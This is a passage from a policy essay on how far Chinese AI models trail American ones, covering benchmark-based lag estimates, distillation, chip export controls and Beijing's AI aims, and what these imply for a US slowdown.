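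The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), reported a larger gap. In May it placed DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5, a model about eight months older. CAISI assigns each model *i* a capability *θᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty *δⱼ*, choosing the values that best fit all the results. The chance that the model solves the task is *σ*(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*), where *σ* is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics get equal weight. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a gap of about six months.

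Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked only at the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The lower end of the range comes from 70 short tasks. The upper end comes from simulated networks where a model must complete a long attack by itself, and UK AISI considers that evidence weaker because it has fewer such tests.

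Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated in its September update that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used METR's measurements of how long a task, in human working hours, a model can complete half the time. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy, but the figure is close to Epoch AI's.

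Other widely quoted comparisons give scores but no dates. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The testing company Artificial Analysis scores models from 0 to 100 on an index that leans towards coding and office tasks, and others convert those scores into a lag in months.

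| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | To December 2025 | American and Chinese models, combined index | 7 months on average since 2023 |
| Caixin Global on Stanford's AI Index | April 2026 | Best American and Chinese models | 2.7 per cent |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | Open and closed models, combined index | 4 months on average since January |
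| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01, from Artificial Analysis | July 2026 | Kimi K3, everyday usefulness | About 1.5 months |
| Tom's Hardware on Mozilla | September 2026 | Open and closed models, length of task | 4.4 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread comes from whether developers could see the test questions. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, as Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reported in June. *How far behind are open models?* gives the same figures, based on nine public and eight private benchmarks. Similarly, DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old on the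 benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but ones that were eight months old on CAISI's tests.

This need not involve cheating. Many companies in both countries buy training data aimed at the benchmarks on which they trail, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, and this still brings some real improvement. The private tests also differ. GLM-5.2 was about seven months behind on one and a year behind on another, but it beat GPT-5.5, then two months old, on a new test of office work that it could not have trained for. Private results still deserve more weight as a measure of general ability, because a laboratory cannot prepare for questions it has not seen. For the first half of 2026, they suggest a lead closer to eight months than four.

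The size of the gap also depends on which skill is tested. Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 81 against 85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of work at a computer terminal, but only 13 against 26 on long programming projects. An index made up mostly of short coding tasks will show a smaller gap than one that includes long projects.

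The lead looks smallest when measured in percentages, partly because the best models already solve nearly everything on the easier tests. GPT-5.5 stands 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, which means its odds of solving a task are about 14 times higher. If DeepSeek's model has an even chance at a task, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 per cent of the time. But if DeepSeek's model solves a task 97 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 can lead by at most 3 percentage points. CAISI's results fit this pattern, with DeepSeek's model scoring 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 100 per cent on one mathematics test, and 44 and 78 per cent on a private test that involved rewriting programs in another language.

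A percentage gap also depends on where the scale starts. The top score on Epoch AI's index is nearly 160 and rises by 14 points a year, so a year of progress adds only about 9 per cent, and a 5 per cent gap equals more than half a year. Chatbot Arena, the source of Abiri's figures, rates models much as chess federations rate players, and only the differences between ratings matter. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage gap without changing how often one model beats another. Tveit Ihle's data also show that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, so Abiri's series ends close to the low point.

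### Kimi K3 and the autumn

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the news jolted Silicon Valley, where people had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. The model ranked first in Arena's test of front-end coding (building web pages and their controls), ahead of the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported David Sacks' argument that the United States could not afford to slow development with excessive regulation.

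Kimi K3 did less well on other tests. Artificial Analysis gave it 57 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 60, which scaling01 converts to a gap of about a month and a half. The same blogger calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 on Epoch AI's index, which puts Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the nearest American models, or about six months behind on the fitted lines. Moonshot had published results for 35 benchmarks, none of them on cybersecurity. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) provided cybersecurity results. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 exploit-writing tasks, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so in 20. Chinese models had not caught up, but they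 had gained ground. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten and clearly beat GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that was only a month old.

Kimi K3 also allows a rare estimate of the forward-looking gap, which is how long Chinese models will take to match an existing American one. Anthropic launched its Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026, and scaling01 puts its score at about 161 points. If Chinese models as a group continued on their trend, they would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after the launch. Moonshot and Z.ai, whose trends are faster, would reach it in late December, a little under nine months after the launch. Kimi K3 appeared more than three months after the launch, so the trends imply that if American laboratories had stopped work that day, Chinese ones would have caught up in five to eight months.

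Extending trends much further is risky, and the indexes differ on the direction of the trend. Mozilla found that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would overtake closed ones in less than a year. Chinese models would take the lead in late 2027 if the trend in the Artificial Analysis index continued, but would not do so if the trend in Epoch AI's index continued.

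Results from the autumn did not support the forecasts that Chinese models would overtake American ones. By November Artificial Analysis had Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The gap had grown from 3 points in July to 18, but the company had changed its tests in between, so the two figures are not comparable. The article's headline gives a gap of up to nine months, which is a projection of what could happen if tighter chip rules and better defenses against distillation hold Chinese developers back, not a measurement. The article also cites a gap of six to seven months "in intelligence" from Epoch AI. That is probably the finding of Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which covers only cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight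 models* also reports an autumn lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The American lead had probably widened since July, and these results suggest it was closer to six or seven months than to nine.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these estimates date a model from its release, or at least from the day outsiders could run it. Companies finish models earlier than that, so the estimates are off by any difference between the average American and Chinese delays. If American developers hold their models back for three months on average and Chinese developers for one, a measured gap of six months is really eight.

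American companies can use a model internally for months before the public gets a comparable one. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. Claude Fable 5, a public model with almost the same score, followed in June, about three and a half months after the staff got access. In July scaling01 guessed that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, and by mid-September both models were on public leaderboards. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Epoch AI warned that the true lag might exceed four months because of unreleased models. Much less is known about how long Chinese companies wait. The blogger suspects that they do less safety testing before release, which would add about a month to the real lead.

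Because of this error, the measured lead shrinks when the government delays the release of American models, even if research inside the companies continues as before. Scaling01 thinks this explains part of Kimi K3's apparent catch-up, because American companies were unsure what they could legally release after the government's intervention in June. Opponents of restrictions can then cite the smaller gap as proof that restrictions are too risky for the country. For the argument about power, though, a strong model still counts as part of the lead even if only its developer and the government can use it.

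By these measurements, premise 2 holds for a year-long halt unless the rival also slows, but fails for a rule that delays research by a few days or weeks. A six-month halt is within the range of error, so nobody can say with confidence whether the lead would survive it.

### Talent, electricity, data and adoption

Some people accept these numbers and still think China is winning because of its other strengths. In the newsletter ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, groups six such claims into what she calls the "but China" bundle. Three are about AI's inputs (talent, electricity and data) and three are about its outputs (commercial success, the use of open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy). She considers them either misinformed or irrelevant to whether the United States can slow down.

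The usual evidence that talent is moving back to China is a few prominent researchers who went home, such as Moonshot's founder. Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019; 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much and have fewer chips for experiments. She concludes that any brain drain during a slowdown would be too small to change progress at the frontier. Her conclusion is convincing for a slowdown of months, but a prohibition lasting years would remove one of the attractions she lists, the chance to work on the newest systems. Her figures come from a period of rapid American growth, so they cannot show how many people would leave under such a prohibition.

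Claims about data are the weakest. China's government can collect a great deal of information about its citizens, but Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, and the country's big platforms do not share their data. Laboratories in both countries therefore start with much the same, mostly Western, text from the internet. Raw text also matters less than it did. Qian quotes an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that first-stage training on such text used 67 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024, with a projected drop to 7 per cent by late 2026. Much of the training now happens at a later stage, on specialized tasks, and the Chinese industry that supplies data for it is still young.

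China's advantage in electricity is harder to dismiss, since it generates about twice as much as the United States. Qian answers that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that China generates less per person, but the government could still connect new data centers. Her better argument is that electricity is useless without advanced chips, and China has far fewer of those. TIME accepts that chips are the bottleneck for now, but argues that ready access to energy could be critical if China gets more of them, through looser export controls or its own factories. Cheap electricity would matter even more if Chinese-made chips needed more power for the same work. China's electricity supply would therefore help it little during a six-month pause but could help it a lot during a five-year one.

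The evidence on adoption is mixed. In August 2026 seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers access hundreds of models, were Chinese open-weight ones. But Mozilla reported in July that open models account for about a third of real-world use and 4 per cent of revenue. Both measures are slightly misleading. OpenRouter counts tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and Chinese models tend to use more of them for the same job. In one study, a DeepSeek model used 23 times more than its OpenAI rival. Revenue understates the adoption of open models because they are designed to be cheap. According to Stanford's index, China also leads in robots and in highly cited research, while American companies attract far more private investment.

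Adoption of Chinese models speeds up the next one only through the revenue it brings in, which so far is small. The strongest argument for worrying about adoption is that American laboratories could lose customers, who pay high prices for American models because they are better. If American models did not improve for a year and free Chinese models caught up, many buyers would have no reason to keep paying, and American laboratories would resume development with less revenue to spend on chips. A short delay would not have that effect, because the American models would still be better when it ended.

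## Whether the rival keeps its pace when the leader slows

Premise 3 is that the rival does not slow down when the leader does. Its defenders usually point to the rival's intentions, but a follower can also slow down involuntarily, because some of its progress comes from quickly adopting the leader's advances. How much it would slow depends on how much it relies on the leader.

The Trump administration describes Chinese developers as dependent on American ones. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo that foreign actors were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract the abilities of American models, according to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*. That same month, America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argued that Chinese models have stayed a few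 months behind since early 2025 because each release follows a round of copying. If that is right, there is little reason to expect China to keep its pace with nothing new to copy. But the steady lag is weaker evidence than the institute thinks. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that the gap between the models has changed little because the ratio of American to Chinese compute has probably changed little too.

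### What a follower gets from the leader

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, gets most of the attention. American laboratories increasingly teach their models new skills by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and the training favors whatever worked. This takes a lot of computing. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts reinforcement learning's share of American firms' computing at more than half, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower that trains on the finished answers skips many of the failed attempts. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. The Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2026), adds that distillation saves Chinese laboratories scarce computing power.

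The known use of US AI models to train Chinese ones grew quickly during 2026. In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. In September it accused five Chinese firms of collecting more than 180 million in five months. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that the practice had spread from research into mainstream industry with Beijing's encouragement. But much of this work is meant to produce small, cheap models for uses such as manufacturing, so the number of documents is weak evidence of how much China's best models depend on the practice.

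A follower also saves on research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only around $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. A competitor who knows which experiments succeeded can skip many of the others. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, and several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so followers still have to do a lot of research themselves. American researchers also learn from Chinese laboratories, which publish many of their methods.

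Sometimes the leader's main contribution is to show that a line of work is worth pursuing. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes an unnamed source who thought that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT. One person's guess about what would have happened is weak evidence, but no benchmark would detect this kind of effect.

Followers can also get training material more cheaply. According to ChinaTalk, frontier laboratories pay a premium for new datasets and practice tasks, which vendors sell more widely some months later for far less. It calls these advantages together "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another. Some of them are obtained illegally. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, told a Senate committee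 in April that distillation was far from the only factor in China's fast-following (Toner 2026). She said that insiders and intrusions into company networks mattered as well.

An American slowdown would affect these channels unevenly. Without new American models, Chinese developers would have no new answers to train on, few new methods to read about and less new data getting cheaper. They could still work through what American companies had already released, perhaps for several months. Theft would remain possible, and spies would have more reason to attempt it if a company kept its best model unreleased. Access to American chips depends on trade policy and would continue unless Washington stopped it.

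### The estimate from the Institute for Progress

In December 2026, ChinaTalk published an analysis of how far behind China would be without any of this help. Its main figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. In IFP's calculation, the leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that ratio should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates, from evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments in passing the skills of its R1 model to smaller ones, that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap. The remaining lead of about 6.5 months is close to the average that Epoch AI measured.

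80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes the benefit as equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which makes the underlying arithmetic easier to see. Sixteen is four doublings. If four doublings are worth 13 months, each is worth 3.25:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

Here log₂ is the number of doublings. Multiplying China's compute by four removes two doublings, or 6.5 months.

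The calculation depends first on how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds a 16-fold fall each year with one way of averaging the data and a 60-fold fall with another. At the slower rate, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute and a fixed budget would need 12 months to reach the leader's present level, which is near IFP's figure. At the faster rate it would need about eight months, leaving distillation to explain only about a month of the observed gap. Both rates may include gains from distillation, since they come from models that were catching up.

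IFP's first step also assumes that all compute goes into better models, although American companies use much of theirs to serve customers. If the compute ratio that counts for research is eight rather than 16, the implied lead falls to just under ten months. Lennart Heim, then at the research organization RAND, made a related point in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* in April 2025. He compared chips to production lines. A manufacturer with few lines can still build one flagship product, but cannot build or sell many.

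The distillation figure is the least certain part. DeepSeek's experiments used small models, and the results varied by subject. Epoch AI found that distillation cut the compute needed several-fold on a test of graduate-level science, but a hundredfold or more on one of mathematics. For broader sets of tasks, it guessed that the reduction was several-fold, probably short of tenfold. Both fourfold and eightfold lie within that range, and by the rule above, doubling or halving the figure changes the answer by 3.25 months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft gave a similar proportion, telling Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation.

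That range includes both fourfold and eightfold, and by the rule above, doubling or halving the figure changes the answer by 3.25 months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft gave a similar proportion, telling Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation.

IFP's calculation leaves little room for Chinese developers to be more efficient in other ways. ChinaTalk defends this by citing Epoch AI's argument that laboratories with less compute can run fewer experiments, and so have no obvious advantage in finding new methods. But ChinaTalk also adds two months to the American lead for models that companies have finished but not released, which makes the real lead about nine months. It also suspects that all the channels of fast-following together are worth more than 6.5 months. If both are right, China would be more than 15 months behind without fast-following,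 and the compute ratio explains only 13 months of that gap.

IFP's estimate compares China with and without distillation while American laboratories keep advancing, so it is only indirect evidence of what would happen if they stopped. China could use distillation to approach the capabilities of the last American model, but not to exceed them. To overtake, it would need its own research, which is 13 months behind judging by compute alone. Chinese developers could build on the skills they had already copied, so overtaking might take anywhere from 6.5 to 13 months.

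### A closing gap, worked through

In a hypothetical case, the leader is seven months ahead and halves its pace. Each month it now makes half a month of progress at its old rate, while a rival that does not depend on it at all still makes a full month's progress. The gap closes by half a month per month, and the rival draws level after 14 months.

If half of the rival's pace depends on the leader's, halving the leader's pace cuts the rival's to three-quarters of what it was. The gap then closes at (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 months per month, so a seven-month lead disappears in 28 months. For a lead of *L* months, the rival draws level after *L* ÷ ((1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)) months, where *p* is the leader's new pace as a fraction of the old one and *s* is the share of the rival's pace that depends on the leader's.

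| Share of the rival's pace that depends on the leader | Time to draw level, leader at half pace | Time to draw level, leader stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 months | 7 months |
| A quarter | About 19 months | About 9 months |
| Half | 28 months | 14 months |
| Three-quarters | 56 months | 28 months |
| All | Never | Never |

The half in this example is a different quantity from the half in IFP's estimate. IFP estimated how much distillation reduces a 13-month lead while both countries run at full speed. Here, the half is the share of China's monthly progress that would disappear if American progress stopped. That share is much harder to measure, because American laboratories have not yet slowed down long enough for anyone to observe the effect.

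A constant share is also a simplification. The rival would gain faster than the example implies at first, because it could still learn from the leader's last models, and more slowly later, as less remained to copy. The bottom row is the extreme case, in which a follower can never pass the leader it depends on. mtslive's *America First* made a similar argument in August 2026 and called its own reasoning speculative.

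Even if a rival's pace depends only moderately on the leader's, that dependence matters in a temporary slowdown. After a year at half pace, a leader that started seven months ahead would be one month ahead of a rival whose pace did not depend on the leader's, and four months ahead of a rival whose pace was half dependent on it.

### Limiting inputs or delaying releases

The effect also depends on how the leader slows. ChinaTalk considers two policies. In one, the government or the companies restrict what goes into research, for example by capping compute or limiting the use of AI to automate AI research. In the other, the companies keep building at full speed but wait longer to release each model to the public.

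ChinaTalk concludes that limits on inputs would take away a chunk of the United States' lead, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so a laboratory that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than the share suggests. IFP's figures imply that giving up half of American compute would eventually reduce the lead by 3.25 months. Giving up three-quarters would reduce it by 6.5 months, nearly all of the measured lead, so ChinaTalk's conclusion holds for moderate caps but looks doubtful for severe ones. These estimates don't account for China having weaker American models to learn from.

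ChinaTalk does not count delaying releases as pacing, since capabilities inside American companies would grow as fast as before. If copying American models puts Chinese developers six months ahead of where they would otherwise be, and American companies hold their models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new material to copy. ChinaTalk expects the true gap, measured against American companies' internal models, to stay about the same and perhaps to widen. American companies would lose some revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

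Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, a useful check on both forecasts, argues that only some Chinese laboratories distil, and that the large technology companies rely less on distillation and would lose less if American companies cut off access. ByteDance may fit this description, but Alibaba, also a large technology company, fits it poorly, since Anthropic attributed 151 million of the exchanges it reported in September to Alibaba.

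### How well Chinese developers could manage alone

Several people who know the technical work well think outsiders exaggerate how much China depends on the outputs of frontier models. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that these outputs give a new model a very good start in reasoning, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress or that progress would slow substantially without them.

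Nathan Lambert examined the February accusations in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects. He thought DeepSeek's share, about 150,000 exchanges, would have a negligible effect on its next model. Moonshot and MiniMax collected enough data to improve theirs, but he doubted that anyone could measure the benefit in months. Training on a teacher model's output sometimes makes the student worse, and the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model must learn from its own attempts. Chinese laboratories have built excellent systems for that. He also noted that a student can outperform its teacher, as a smaller Claude model once outperformed the larger one that helped train it.

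Chinese developers have made important discoveries of their own, including DeepSeek's methods for running models with less memory and computing power. Toner called Chinese scientists genuinely innovative, and Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee that distillation does not fully explain their progress. These points rule out total dependence, the bottom row of the table, but not a share of a quarter or a half.

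Some Chinese companies want to depend less on other companies' models. AI Under Heaven reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling any model from outside the company. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost gave another reason, that copying Claude would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap and would make it hard to get ahead. If the ban is meant to avoid angering the White House, it could end when American policy changes. If it is meant to help ByteDance get ahead, it would make the company a more independent competitor regardless of American policy.

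### What happens when American companies stop the copying

American companies are also trying to end the dependence. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide more of their models' reasoning and look harder for suspicious use. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90 to 99 per cent less data, and Hindustan Times reports that the measures might cost the company 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards, and ChinaTalk notes that resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil.

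If the defenses hold, the following months will be the best available test of how much Chinese progress depended on copying. But Washington tightened access to chips in the same season, so a wider gap in early 2027 could come from either the defenses or the chip limits. Tom's Hardware cites reports that DeepSeek was struggling with the new defenses and that Z.ai had delayed releases because it could rent fewer advanced chips.

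Stopping distillation lengthens the American lead, but it also makes the rival less dependent on the leader, so the rival slows less when the leader does. In the worked example, a seven-month lead over a half-dependent rival lasts 28 months if the leader slows to half pace. If stopping distillation raised the lead to 13 months and made the rival fully independent, the lead would last 26 months. The two results are close because of the numbers chosen, and the lead would take time to grow because Chinese models would keep what they had already learned. But a government that cites both the longer lead and the rival's continued dependence as reasons it can slow down is double-counting, because the measures that lengthen the lead also reduce the dependence.

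### If AI does the research

All these calculations treat a month of progress as a fixed amount, which it would not be under recursive self-improvement. If AI systems tripled the speed of research, a two-month pause would give up progress that used to take six months. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to gain more than others from such automation because they can run more copies of better models. The gap could therefore widen even if the compute ratio did not change, and a leader that paused just as the acceleration began would give up its advantage when it was growing fastest.

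To gain what the leader gave up by slowing down, the rival would first have to build models good enough to do the research, and then run them on a sixteenth of the compute. A long enough pause could still let the rival get there first, and its progress would then no longer depend on what American laboratories released. The dependence that makes a slowdown tolerable today is therefore least reliable in the situation that worries Amodei most.

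It is still uncertain how close that situation is. An August 2026 IFP report on automating AI research noted that Anthropic's own tests showed faster progress since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no speed-up. The compute rule above also fits a ban on automated research poorly, because such a ban restricts the process that would make progress compound, while a cap on chips mostly reduces the scale of that process.

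### Chip controls and chip sales

Export controls can reduce China's access to American chips, which an American slowdown would not do by itself. They let Washington slow China's developers along with its own, without Beijing's agreement. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. American laboratories have only about 16 times as much as Chinese ones because so many American chips reach Chinese developers, and by the end of 2027 those chips will provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* says, in discussing Kimi K3, that China is becoming more reliant on American technology to keep its position.

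Some of these chips arrive legally. In January 2026 Washington approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's best, but Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off on buying them. Chinese firms also bought more than a million graphics cards just under the legal limits. Smugglers bring in others. The largest channel is rental. The rules barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent them in Malaysia, Singapore or Norway.

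If China lost all its American chips, its compute would fall to a third and the ratio would rise to 48. Under the rule implied in IFP's figures, that ratio would mean a lead of about 18 months without distillation. This falls within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic has claimed could be secured by closing the loopholes and curbing distillation, but only if both measures work almost completely. Chips already in China would keep working for years, and enforcement has been poor so far. Heim lists chips that Nvidia modified slightly to stay within the rules, memory that Chinese firms stockpiled after news of a coming ban leaked, and about three million chip components that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made for Huawei through a proxy company.

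Enforcement has worked in some places. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. The United States announced further restrictions in November 2026. But controls will matter less as China's own factories improve. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that Chinese chipmaking will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028. Epoch AI thinks the gap in capabilities is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is unsure about later years. Controls could therefore support a slowdown of a year or two much better than a decade-long prohibition.

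It is unclear whether anyone would use the extra lead to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that people in Washington told her stricter controls would make the country more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer.

Some of the best-known people making the rival-advantage argument have also wanted to sell China more chips. Sacks said the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", but as the White House's AI adviser he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. Huang has described China as "nanoseconds behind" and wants to sell it more Nvidia products. 80,000 Hours points to their financial interests, including Sacks's stakes in 449 AI-related companies, which The New York Times found he held while shaping policy. Sacks says ethics officials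 approved his position.

The strategic case for the sales is that they keep Chinese developers using American technology and leave less of the market to Huawei. Beijing seems to take this possibility seriously, since it told its companies to hold off buying the H200 to protect its own chip industry. But this benefit would come in later years, while the argument against slowing is that the next few months are too valuable to lose. IFP's figures imply that sales that doubled China's compute would shorten the American lead by 3.25 months. American laboratories would lose the same amount by working at half pace for six and a half months, if the rival's progress did not depend on theirs at all.

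## What the rival government and its companies want

Beijing told its companies to hold off buying Nvidia's H200 chips, which a government that wanted the lead in AI above everything else probably would not have done. Premise 4 is that the rival wants the lead and would use it to harm others, but either claim could be true without the other. A country's companies could take the lead without its government aiming for it, and the government could then misuse the advantage. Or a government could badly want the lead and use it mainly to sell software and deter attacks.

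### Four motives

China might want four things from AI: commercial success, the spread of AI through its economy, independence from the United States, and dominance through superintelligence. People who talk about a race usually don't distinguish between these motives, but they lead to different predictions about what China would do if American developers slowed down.

A company that wants revenue would see an American slowdown as a chance to win customers, and it would keep training new models until it caught up with its American competitors. After that, each improvement would require more compute, which the company would buy only if customers would pay for the better model.

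A government that mainly wants AI in its factories, hospitals and offices would hardly react if a rival restricted its own AI. It needs good, cheap models rather than the best in the world, and it would rather use its chips to run models than to train ever larger ones.

If Beijing mainly fears depending on American technology or being vulnerable to American power, it would keep building its own chips and models whatever American laboratories did. But it would care how the United States slowed down. A slowdown with tighter chip controls would confirm the fear and might make China speed up, while a slowdown without them might ease the fear a little.

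Only a government seeking dominance through superintelligence would treat the slowdown as its opportunity. It would gather the country's chips into a few huge data centers, spend as much as it could, and either refuse any agreement or cheat on it.

None of the four motives gives China a reason to stop just because the United States did. Evidence that Beijing is not racing to superintelligence therefore does little to weaken premise 3 (that the rival does not slow in turn). The evidence is relevant to how hard China would push, what it would do if it got ahead, and whether it might accept a deal.

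### What the state has planned and paid for

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That year the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a debate from early 2025, an invented Believer and an invented Skeptic argue over whether this started a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

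The Skeptic says Beijing's priorities after 2017 were facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and industrial automation. The state's AI "megaproject" received only about $300 million, split among dozens of small research projects. The Believer's best documentary evidence is a Politburo statement from spring 2023 that stressed the development of AGI. But the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", and an article in the party newspaper, the People's Daily, explained it in roughly that sense a couple of months later. When the industry ministry then funded "AGI" projects, in the same round as the metaverse, it asked for data centers with 1,024 chips, about a hundredth of the size of the largest American clusters.

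China's main AI policy since then has been the "AI Plus" programme, which the State Council set out in 2025. The translator David Cowhig (2026) lists its six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government, and international cooperation. The plans include farm machinery, "intelligent teachers" and care for the elderly. One item, automated research and development, could contribute to recursive self-improvement, but most of the programme is about getting people and firms to use AI. A newsletter issue copied at Personal Learnings notes that the programme does not directly mention AGI, and that Xi Jinping did not mention AGI when he addressed a special Politburo session on AI.

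Spending followed the same pattern, at least until early 2025. The Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan over five years, about $28 billion a year, but spread it over chips, robotics, new materials, biomanufacturing and low-altitude aviation. The backers of Stargate, an American data center project, intended to spend $100 billion a year on computing alone. Alibaba planned to invest $52.4 billion over three years, the most any private Chinese company had committed to AI infrastructure. That was about $17.5 billion a year, less than a quarter of what Amazon spent in 2024.

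Low spending could reflect a lack of chips more than a lack of ambition, as the Believer argues. The Skeptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among small data centers, many of which stood partly idle. This is fairly good evidence about 2024 but weaker evidence about 2026, when Chinese laboratories were training much better models and complaining loudly about the chip shortage.

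Beijing's proposals for international rules also fit poorly with the idea that it is secretly racing to develop AI. In The Wire China in September 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge University's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and the researcher Kristy Loke reported that Chinese scientists and policy experts had set up a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and that Premier Li Qiang had announced an action plan calling for global technical standards. A country that is behind gives up very little by making such proposals, since rules that bind everyone restrict the leader most. China's domestic rules are better evidence against a secret race, because they delayed its own companies.

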